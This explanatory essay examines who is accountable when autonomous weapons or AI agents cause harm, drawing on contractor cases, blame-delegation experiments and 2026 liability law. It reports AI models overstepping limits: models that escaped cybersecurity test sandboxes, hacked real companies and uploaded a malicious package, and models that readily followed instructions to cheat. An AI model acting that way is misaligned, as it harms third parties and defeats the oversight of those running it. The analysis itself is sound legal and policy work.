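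- Child soldiers can act unpredictably and may be too young to have a guilty mind. But the law bans their use in order to protect children, and a machine needs no such protection.
- Animals are the closest match, because armies train them and limit their use to keep them predictable. But hardly any international law deals with them. The only mention she found in a treaty on the law of war is a ban on booby traps attached to animals or their carcasses.

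She thinks comparing these systems to weapons understates how independently they act, while the other three comparisons overstate it. An army can rewrite a machine's software or switch it to a mode in which a person decides, and an enemy can hack it. All four comparisons also suggest a single physical object, but an autonomous weapon might be a swarm of drones, a network of sensors and vehicles, or a piece of malware. She therefore wants new rules on testing, training and accountability. *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, her summary for Just Security, proposes a separate treaty on "unconventional warfighters".

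Crootof warns convincingly against choosing a comparison because it gives the answer one wants. But she sets a high standard, since no comparison fits perfectly. She herself accepts that a self-driving truck might count as a vehicle under a speed limit and as a driver when deciding who pays for an accident. Lawyers could similarly treat an autonomous gun as a weapon when they review its design and as something like a dog when they ask who should be held responsible for what it does.

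Her argument also relies on these systems being unpredictable. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that unpredictability, even in a weapon that learns, does not necessarily prevent meaningful human control. An officer who cannot predict each shot can still decide where to place the gun and when to switch it on. In a statement quoted in Principles into Practice, the British government denies that autonomy leaves any gap in how the law of war applies. That may be true, but the law can apply to a killing without anyone being held accountable for it.

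Baker and Crootof disagree less about dogs than they appear to, because they are asking different questions. Baker asks who ought to answer for what a dog does, and says the handler is accountable. Crootof asks about the law of war crimes, and says it is unclear whether anybody would be accountable under it if a war dog carried explosives under a school bus. One of her own examples supports Baker's view. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks in training, so in battle the dogs ran towards the familiar smell. The army did not expect this, but it was easy to see afterwards who had made the mistake.

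The child soldier comparison also suggests a way to assign criminal responsibility, though Crootof does not pursue it. Using child soldiers is itself a war crime, so a commander is guilty before a child has fired a shot. In 2012 international courts convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga and the former Liberian president Charles Taylor over the use of children in war. A criminal ban on autonomous weapons would similarly make somebody guilty of fielding one, even if nobody could have foreseen the death it caused. Crootof thinks states are unlikely to agree to such a ban.

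Hired fighters are not among her four comparisons. They would presumably fail her test too, because a contractor is a person who can understand the law and break it on purpose. But unlike animals, contractors have been the subject of a great deal of law, and real cases show what happened when a government gave armed work to people outside its chain of command.

### A shooting at a checkpoint

Suppose the American army runs a checkpoint abroad during a war. A family's car stops a little late, and gunfire kills both parents. The relatives' chances depend on who or what fired:

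- A soldier shoots although he can see that the car has stopped and that the family is no threat.
- An American guard does exactly the same. His company works under a Defense Department contract that lets him fire only in self-defence.
- The army's autonomous gun mistakes the car for an attacker's. The army tested it properly, and nobody had found the fault that caused the mistake.
- The same gun makes the same mistake while a company runs it for the army. The company's staff maintain it, set its limits and switch it on.

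| | Whom could prosecutors try? | Whom could the family sue in the United States? | Does the state answer? | What could the family get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | The soldier, and anyone who ordered the shooting | In practice nobody | Yes | A conviction, but no right to damages |
| Contractor | The guard, under MEJA | The company and the guard | Probably, because running a checkpoint is governmental work | A conviction, and damages if they win |
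| Army's gun | Probably nobody | The manufacturer, with little chance of winning | Only if using the gun broke the law of war | An explanation, if the army publishes one |
| Gun run by a contractor | Probably nobody | The company and the manufacturer, with little chance of winning | Probably on the same terms as for the army's gun | An explanation, if the army or the company gives one |

In every row, the government may also compensate the relatives. Crootof notes that states can do this voluntarily, but the family cannot demand it.

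The table makes people and machines look more different than they are, because it compares crimes by the soldier and the guard with a hidden fault in the gun. If the soldier had honestly and reasonably mistaken the car for a bomber's, his row would look almost the same as the row for the army's gun. No court would convict him, the family could not sue anyone, and the government could deny that it had broken the law.

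The rows for the guns change if somebody was careless. Suppose the gun had fired at two empty parked cars the week before, and the person in charge read the log but left the gun switched on. If that person is an army officer, a court-martial could try him for involuntary manslaughter or dereliction of duty. He might also be guilty of a war crime, if recklessness is enough for one. The family still could not sue the army.

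Hiring a company to run the gun makes punishment for neglect less likely but damages more likely. If the company's technician ignored the log, federal prosecutors could use MEJA to charge him with involuntary manslaughter, as they did with the two contractors who shot at a car in Kabul. They could not charge him with dereliction of duty, which is a military offence, and a court-martial of an American civilian might be unconstitutional. But the family could sue the company with some hope of success, especially if its contract required it to report misfires.

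In the army's case, much depends on whether anyone had clear orders to look after the gun. A US military monograph by Brennan Deveraux (2026) identifies a gap in Department of War policy on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It proposes a framework based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, focusing on how people set a mission's limits. If such a policy named the officer who had authorised the gun, investigators would know whom to question first.

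The relatives may not know which row of the table applies to them. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), also by Baker, predicts that armies will generally prefer weapons that can work either autonomously or by remote control. Outsiders will find it difficult or impossible to tell whether a machine or a person chose the target. Baker uses this against the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, because a violation that nobody can see is an awkward basis for regulating war. This uncertainty is a more serious problem for accountability, because if an operator shot the family deliberately by remote control, the army could blame a fault in the gun and the relatives would have no way to check.

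### Likenesses and differences

Most of the likenesses concern the people who hand over the decision to fire:

- The government puts fewer of its own soldiers at risk, so it may find it politically easier to use force.
- The commander sets the task and its limits but does not choose each target.
- The supplier often knows more than the client about how good the guards or the software are.
- Command responsibility seldom reaches the commander in either case.
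- Several people contribute to the decision, and each can blame the others.

Autonomous weapons differ from hired fighters mostly at the moment of firing and afterwards. A guard's guilty mind matters because a court can convict him, and because the fear of prison may stop him from shooting. But a threat deters people only if they believe it, and so few contractors had stood trial that a guard in Baghdad had little reason to worry. The officers and engineers behind an autonomous weapon can also fear punishment, though they may think about it less when the death is uncertain and months away.

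A guard can refuse to fire. At Nisour Square, most of the Blackwater team chose not to, although they were in the same convoy and had heard the same radio warnings as the men who did. Guns with identical software might all have fired. A guard ordered to shoot prisoners can also report the order, if he is willing to lose his job, whereas a gun will carry it out unless somebody has built in a limit that prevents it. However, a gun fixed at a checkpoint cannot leave for a traffic circle against instructions, as Blackwater's shift leader did. How much it matters that a gun cannot refuse depends on whether a government is more likely to give unlawful orders or to have trouble getting lawful ones obeyed.

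Machines may be easier to get evidence from than people. A gun has no right against self-incrimination, so investigators could use its log at once, without the trouble that the guards' compelled statements caused in the Nisour Square case. Together with the directives that Devitt proposes, the log could show what a commander had authorised and what the gun did. It could also show whether a person was controlling the gun remotely. But the army or the company would hold these records. In the Abu Ghraib lawsuit the government withheld the interrogators' names as state secrets, and it could try to do the same with a weapon's software.

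A state is usually easier to hold responsible when the weapon belongs to its army. A claimant against Russia would have to prove who controlled Wagner in Mali, but nobody would have to prove who controlled the gun at the checkpoint. This advantage could disappear if a government secretly supplied autonomous weapons to a militia or a company. Investigators may learn much less from a crashed drone with no markings than from a captured fighter, who can say who sent him.

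### Would it be enough to find the responsible person?

Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, and Schieman observes that such arguments have become common in the literature. Many replies try to identify someone responsible, such as the commander or the programmer. The history of contractors casts doubt on how much this would achieve. The people who shot civilians at Nisour Square and abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib were capable of guilt, yet most contractors suspected by investigators of such crimes were never tried. So even if Sparrow is wrong and someone is responsible for every wrongful killing by a machine, many of those people might never be tried either.

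The evidence that contractors mostly escaped punishment is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how many of the reported shootings were crimes. Abu Ghraib provides better evidence, since courts convicted soldiers over the abuses there but no contractors.

Contractors escaped accountability partly because they were outside the chain of command. An officer who fields an autonomous gun is inside it, so the record of soldiers, whom courts tried far more often, should be a better guide than the record of contractors to what would happen to him.

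The soldiers' record is not very reassuring, however. *Strengthening American War Crimes Accountability* (2020) begins by conceding that the United States receives "periodic and appropriate criticism" for failing to hold its service members accountable. Most of the soldiers whom courts convicted had pulled the trigger or abused the prisoner themselves. When an autonomous gun fires, no one pulls the trigger. The people who might be responsible are officers, officials and engineers who made their decisions earlier and elsewhere, and courts have rarely convicted people in that position, even after Abu Ghraib and Nisour Square.

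This is a better reason to accept the claim than the contractors' record alone. An autonomous weapon shifts responsibility from people whom courts sometimes convict to people whom they rarely convict. If a company runs the weapon, the jurisdiction problems that arise with contractors also apply. Identifying the responsible person would still be worthwhile, because an army can discipline an officer even if no court would convict them, and a victim's family may be able to sue a company even if prosecutors don't charge its staff.

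### Did contractors escape only because nobody tried?

A critic could accept all this and still say that we can learn nothing from contractors about the hardest cases, in which the officers are blameless. In the contractor cases, there were culprits. According to Human Rights First, the law already covered most of what they had done, but the will to use it was missing. When the government wanted to convict Nicholas Slatten, it tried him three times. But if nobody could have known about the fault in the gun at the checkpoint, even the most determined prosecutor has nobody to charge.

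This objection is right about gaps in responsibility that exist in principle. Whether anyone is responsible for an unforeseeable fault depends on what responsibility requires, and we can't settle that by counting contractors who went unpunished. Their record is relevant only where somebody ignored a misfire, skipped a test or set the limits too wide.

How much of a gap this leaves depends on how common such cases are. The hidden fault at the checkpoint need not involve a bad choice by anyone, so DKI APCSS goes too far in arguing that any accountability gap created by AI comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. If that were true, a human failure would lie behind every gap for machines, as it did for contractors. Still, an army should meet few faults of this kind if it tests its weapons properly and reads their logs. If it does neither,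 it can hardly call its accidents unforeseeable.

A lack of will to prosecute does not fully explain the contractor record either. The second team of prosecutors in the Nisour Square case was determined, but still lost years to procedural errors. Where the will was missing, there was often a reason. For example, the agency that knew most about some guards' shootings also depended on those guards.

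An army that depends on its autonomous guns could have similar reasons to blame a wrongful shooting on a technical fault. To the victim's family, this would look the same as a gap of principle, because in both cases the army would say that nobody could have known. They could find out which it was only if someone independent of the army examined the test results, the earlier misfires and the log.

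## Does the contractor record bear on AI agents that act for companies and governments?

The contractor record is partly relevant to AI agents. A company that gives an AI agent a job sets the goal and leaves the steps to the agent, much as a ministry does with the guards it hires. Either may later deny causing any harm that results. But most of the harm that AI agents do is not lethal, and it usually happens in countries with working courts. The contractor cases about jurisdiction and war zones therefore matter less here than the ordinary law on when a client is responsible for work it has delegated.

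### Does delegating a wrong shift the blame?

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people can avoid punishment by letting someone else make an unfair decision. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally or unfairly, with nine points each for A and player B and one each for the other two. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two players, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points in total from the rest of the group.

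When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 17 per cent of them delegated when nobody could punish them and 56 per cent did when somebody could. Delegating also earned them more on average than choosing either split themselves. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers did not start punishing delegators more heavily as the rounds went on.

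In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. When the die produced that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some blame away from A, but less than delegating to a person did. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that blame shifted even to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not to one who only started a random draw.

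An AI agent falls somewhere between player B, the human delegate, and the die, because it makes something like a choice but has no points to lose. If people see it as a die, a company that delegates to it will keep more of the blame than one that hires a contractor. If they see it as a person, they will blame something that cannot be punished. The experiments did not test delegation to an AI, so they do not show which is more likely, and students dividing small sums of money may not assign blame as a jury would. Still, the results resemble what happened after the Nisour Square killings, when prosecutors charged several guards and nobody above them.

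Delegation may also change what people ask for. In one experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one to six US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Of those who reported the numbers themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a simple program report for them. About 75 per cent of those who wrote the program's rules were honest, compared with about half of those who chose examples to train it and only about 15 per cent of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

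The last figure probably makes people look worse than they are, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy. But the pattern makes sense, since it is easier to ask for a profit than to order a lie. Similarly, a client of a security company, such as a ministry, can tell it to keep a road open without asking how, and so never have to order anyone to shoot.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. Requests to cheat were about as common, or only slightly more common, when the instructions were for a model, but the models complied more often. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent in a tax game and about 95 per cent in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting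 to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

### Is an AI agent more like an employee or an independent contractor?

Under the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The jury in the Abu Ghraib case held CACI liable on this basis. But a client is usually not liable for wrongs committed by an independent contractor. A delivery company has to pay if its driver runs somebody over, but a taxi passenger does not have to pay if the taxi driver does.

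Courts decide whether a worker is an employee mainly by who controls how the work is done, but they also consider who supplies the tools and whether the worker runs a separate business. In 2020 the British Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not liable for sexual assaults that a self-employed doctor had allegedly committed while examining its job applicants. The doctor had other patients and carried his own insurance. His situation helps to explain why companies are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, who control their own work, can insure against accidents, and can be sued themselves.

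There are several exceptions. A client is liable for its own carelessness if it picks an obviously unfit contractor or interferes in the work and causes an accident. It may also be liable without fault if the work is especially dangerous. In an English case from 1934, a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to the curtains. The company had to pay for the damage. There are also duties that nobody can delegate. In 2013 the British Supreme Court held that a local council could owe such a duty to a ten-year-old girl who had suffered brain damage in a school swimming lesson, even though an outside contractor had supplied the teacher and the lifeguard.

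Guarding a road with machine guns is highly dangerous work, so these exceptions should apply to armed guards. They have helped few victims of military contractors because the client was usually a government with immunity.

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so it is neither an employee nor a contractor. Courts still have to decide whether to extend the rule for employees or the rule for contractors to it, and the usual test for choosing between them gives a mixed result. A company that deploys an agent can tell it how to work, read its records and stop it at any moment, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. But the company usually did not train the agent and cannot inspect what it has learned. The company rents the agent from a developer with many other clients, as it might hire an outside specialist.

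A client escapes liability for an independent contractor's acts partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. If the law treated an AI agent as an independent contractor, the victim might have nobody to sue. Courts should therefore treat the agent as if it were an employee of whoever deploys it. If a company instead buys a finished service, such as bookkeeping, from a firm that uses AI agents, that firm is the independent contractor and should be liable for what its agents do.

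A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), supports the same conclusion. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot only answered questions, but a company would have an even weaker excuse for an agent it had authorised to act.

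People harmed by a government's AI agent may be worse off. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers wrongs by federal employees, and software is not an employee. Suppose an agent that schedules maintenance for a federal hospital cancels a repair, and this injures a patient. The patient would have to show that some official was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. If no official was careless, the claim would fail, because the Act does not make the government liable without fault.

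### How can a court judge something without intentions?

An employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and many wrongs require a particular state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by using software that has no intentions. They propose that the law either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or disregard intentions and require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

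Ayres and Balkin argue that the law applies subjective tests to people to protect their liberty. An American politician who sues over a false story, for example, must show that its author knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because otherwise people might be afraid to criticise politicians. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued. They conclude that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

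Their main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes for a real person. They would treat the model as a product with a possibly defective design rather than compare it with a careless journalist, because it does not investigate anything before it answers. They would ask whether its makers had chosen the training material carefully, tested the model, and filtered out harmful answers. If one company trained the model, a second adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its part in the work.

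This is a sensible way to deal with most civil claims, but their two ideas can conflict. If a human employee breaks into a competitor's computer to win a contract, the employer may have to pay even if it trained and supervised that employee well. If an AI agent does the same and liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care in designing and using it, a careful company pays nothing. The company would then reduce its liability by replacing a person with an agent, which Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. To avoid this, courts would have to compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person and hold the company liable whenever the agent fell short.

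Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to attribute intentions to AI agents. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and developed strategies that nobody had given them. They think courts should weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the agent a legal person. This approach could help a victim whose claim depends on intent. It would be much harder to justify in a criminal trial, because it could send a manager who may have done nothing wrong to prison for an intention that only the software had.

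### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Liability applies after harm has been done. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law, at least in government and other high-stakes settings. Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within limits set by rules that include core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper's term for an agent that obeys its user even when that means breaking the law is "AI henchman".

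The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, whereas the law has only ever placed them on people and the organisations they run. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as an addition to holding developers and users liable. They think it matters most in government, where immunities make liability a weak safeguard. A government staffed by AI agents that follow unlawful orders would also lose an old protection against tyranny, since human officials sometimes refuse such orders.

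The contractor cases support this argument. Lawsuits and prosecutions rarely reached the people who hired the guards and interrogators, so it mattered a lot whether the guards and interrogators themselves were willing to refuse. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that AI models from 2024 refused less often than people did.

Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already read and reason about laws as written and look up new ones, and that they might consult a lawyer in a hard case. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that some developers already instruct their models to obey the law.

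An agent can refuse an unlawful order only if it knows the facts. An official could divide an unlawful operation into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different agent, or give the agent false information. Lawyers also disagree about what the law requires, and a government could insist on an agent that accepted its own lawyers' reading. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" shows how this might happen. An agent that refused only unlawful orders would fit that wording, but there would still be a dispute over whether the agent or the Pentagon decides what is lawful.

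### Liability law at the end of 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anybody was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a likely defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so the directive doesn't cover the loss if an agent pays an invoice twice. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

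California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame somebody else. The law stops a company from treating its agent as a separate wrongdoer, but it does not make a careful company liable. A company can still make an argument close to Matthias's about learning machines, as long as the company bases it on foreseeability rather than autonomy.

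Congress has not yet passed a federal rule. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is probably the proposal described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

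A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a rule overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a rule could have put California's law at risk. According to Transformer, by December none of the three main bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws.

State legislators can choose from very different approaches. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that would treat the most advanced models as products and let courts hold several companies in the supply chain liable for an entire loss. A second draft bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim could not prove negligence, a defect, or the absence of human control.

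The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, takes the opposite approach. It would protect a developer that had not caused critical harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Military contractors have a comparable defence when they do what the government ordered, but in those cases the government has approved the particular thing that caused the harm. Under the bill, a developer could publish a poor safety protocol and still qualify if nobody checked it.

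The contractor record supports liability without fault, because it shows how hard fault is to prove when the defendant and its client hold most of the evidence. The main objection is that a developer might have to pay for harm a customer caused by using the model against the developer's advice. Letting the developer recover the money from that customer would answer much of this objection, provided the customer can pay.

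### Models that broke out of their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

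Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed another, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). OpenAI has disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems.

The immediate victims were the organisations whose systems the models entered. They presumably had to find out what the models had done and repair any damage. Anyone who installed the malicious package would also have been at risk. So far the developers have responded mainly by publishing accounts of what went wrong. These are useful, but the companies whose conduct is in question wrote them and also hold the logs. The same problem arose in Iraq, where the State Department collected the first statements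 about shootings by its own contractors.

A criminal conviction seems unlikely, because the main American hacking statute requires intentional access to a computer without permission, and the testers meant the models to attack a simulation. A civil claim for negligence is more promising, because reasonable care should prevent testers from connecting a model to the internet while it is trying to hack. It therefore seems possible in principle to hold someone responsible for these incidents, because people set up the tests and could have checked the connection.

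The new laws would give the victims only limited help. The EU's product liability rules do not compensate companies, and may not apply at all to a model that is not yet on the market. California's law would stop a developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted on its own, but the victim would still have to prove negligence. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering this case, since breaking into a stranger's computer during a test is an unintended action against a third party.

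Designing the agents to follow the law might not have prevented the break-ins either. Attacking a simulated computer is legal, so a model that believed its instructions could have carried out the attack while trying to obey the law. The models needed to give more weight to the evidence that the targets were real, and to stop when they were unsure.

The European Commission may be the first authority to demand a formal answer from AI developers. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose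 models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act exempts research on a model before its release, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers this kind of testing. It should not protect tests of a model that is already on sale, and it excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that they never meant to test in the real world, and the Commission can answer that the tests took place there. Even if the Commission wins, a fine would not go to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

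### Agents with nobody behind them

In all these incidents, everyone knew or could find out which company had been running the model, but that may not always be so. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that legal persons other than humans have always acted through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. This is true of companies and of the Hindu idols and rivers to which some countries give legal personality, but an AI agent can act without such people.

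Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, there is nobody to sue. They compare it with a ship, whose owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if the owner does not appear. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. Leibo and colleagues would give the agent only the legal personality this requires, without deciding whether it is conscious.

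The ship is a good model for an agent that has money, but each ship is unique and must eventually enter a port, whereas somebody can copy an agent and run it in another country. A victim would also get nothing from an agent with an empty account. Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the question is how to enforce the law. For example, Wagner and its leader were both legal persons, but this did very little for the families in Moura. It would be more useful to require a named and insured operator for every agent that can spend money or act on other people's systems, though criminals would ignore the requirement.

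### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some combinations of people and AI agents, no satisfactory way of dividing responsibility can exist. They set four conditions for an acceptable division:

- Only those who helped to cause an outcome may bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
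- At least one participant must have a share that is not trivial.
- The shares must add up to one.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. For example, an agent recommends trades, a trader reacts, and the agent adapts to the reaction. An agent's "compound autonomy" is the product of two measures of its independence. The first is roughly the share of its actions that come from its own policy rather than from what its supervisor would approve. The second is the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. The lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop is written *a*.

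According to the paper, nobody in the loop can foresee some of its outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares of responsibility of *n* participants can therefore total at most *n*(1 − *a*). The four conditions contradict each other when this maximum is less than one, which happens when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three participants, the threshold is two thirds. In the paper's trading example, *a* is 0.621, so each participant can bear up to 0.379 of the responsibility, and the total of 1.137 is enough to cover all of it. If *a* rises to 0.7, the total falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The theorem does not apply where people only review an agent's work and the agent does not adapt to them.

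The paper tests its formulas on 3,000 simulated groups. According to the paper, this checks only whether the model is consistent with itself, and nobody has yet measured the autonomy of agents in real organisations.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which does not match how people or courts usually think about responsibility. Suppose somebody loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of a death is one in six, but hardly anyone would say that the shooter bears only a sixth of the responsibility if the stranger dies. Under negligence law, a person who takes a foreseeable and unreasonable risk may have to pay for all the resulting harm. Courts can also hold several people each liable for the full loss, so responsibility need not be a fixed amount divided among them. The paper mentions this practice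 as a precedent for governing systems above its threshold, but the practice was ordinary law long before AI agents existed.

The proof also has a problem. The claim that nobody can foresee an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a* seems to fail when the outcome is likely anyway. If a loop causes losses on nine days out of ten, everybody involved can predict losses with 90 per cent confidence, however little they know about what the agents believe.

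Other assumptions fit real organisations poorly:

- The model contains only individual people and AI agents, and no companies. In practice the company that set up the loop is usually the first defendant.
- For the outcomes that matter in the proof, people outside the loop have no causal influence. But a manager outside it may have chosen the agents, set their limits and had the power to switch them off.
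- The loop must settle into a stable state. A market crash in which trading agents drive each other to sell faster and faster is outside the theorem's scope.
- AI agents can bear shares of responsibility. A group could therefore satisfy all four conditions by assigning most of the responsibility to software that cannot pay or explain itself.

The theorem also implies that a longer loop is easier to govern, since the threshold rises from one half with two participants to nine tenths with ten. The contractor record suggests the opposite, because each additional participant gave the others someone else to blame. The paper is right that feedback makes it harder to determine who caused what, but it does not show that accountability is impossible for organisations that courts can hold liable as a whole.

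### What changes when nobody dies?

Money can make up for much of the harm that AI agents do. A company that loses a week's sales because of someone else's agent mainly wants compensation and an assurance that it won't happen again. It has less need to find someone guilty than a family whose parents died at a checkpoint. Sparrow's argument was about what an army owes the people it kills, so it has little force when an agent orders the wrong parts. Insurance and no-fault liability can therefore do more for the victims of AI agents than for the victims of weapons.

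In other ways, smaller harms are harder to deal with. Common-law courts often refuse to compensate a purely financial loss caused by negligence if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Few people will hire a lawyer over a few hundred dollars. An agent might make the same small mistake with a hundred thousand customers, none of whom knows about the others. Nisour Square became notorious, but nobody may notice a harm spread so thinly. Regulators and group lawsuits are better suited to such harms than individual claims.

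But some of the harm is lethal. Gervais and Nay discuss lawsuits that blame a chatbot's provider for deaths, and an agent that managed a hospital's medicines could kill a patient. If this happened at home, prosecutors could consider manslaughter charges against anyone grossly careless, without the disputes over jurisdiction that delayed the contractor cases. But if an army used an agent to choose which houses to raid abroad, and soldiers killed a family in the wrong one, the relatives would again face government immunity, secret records and a court in another country.
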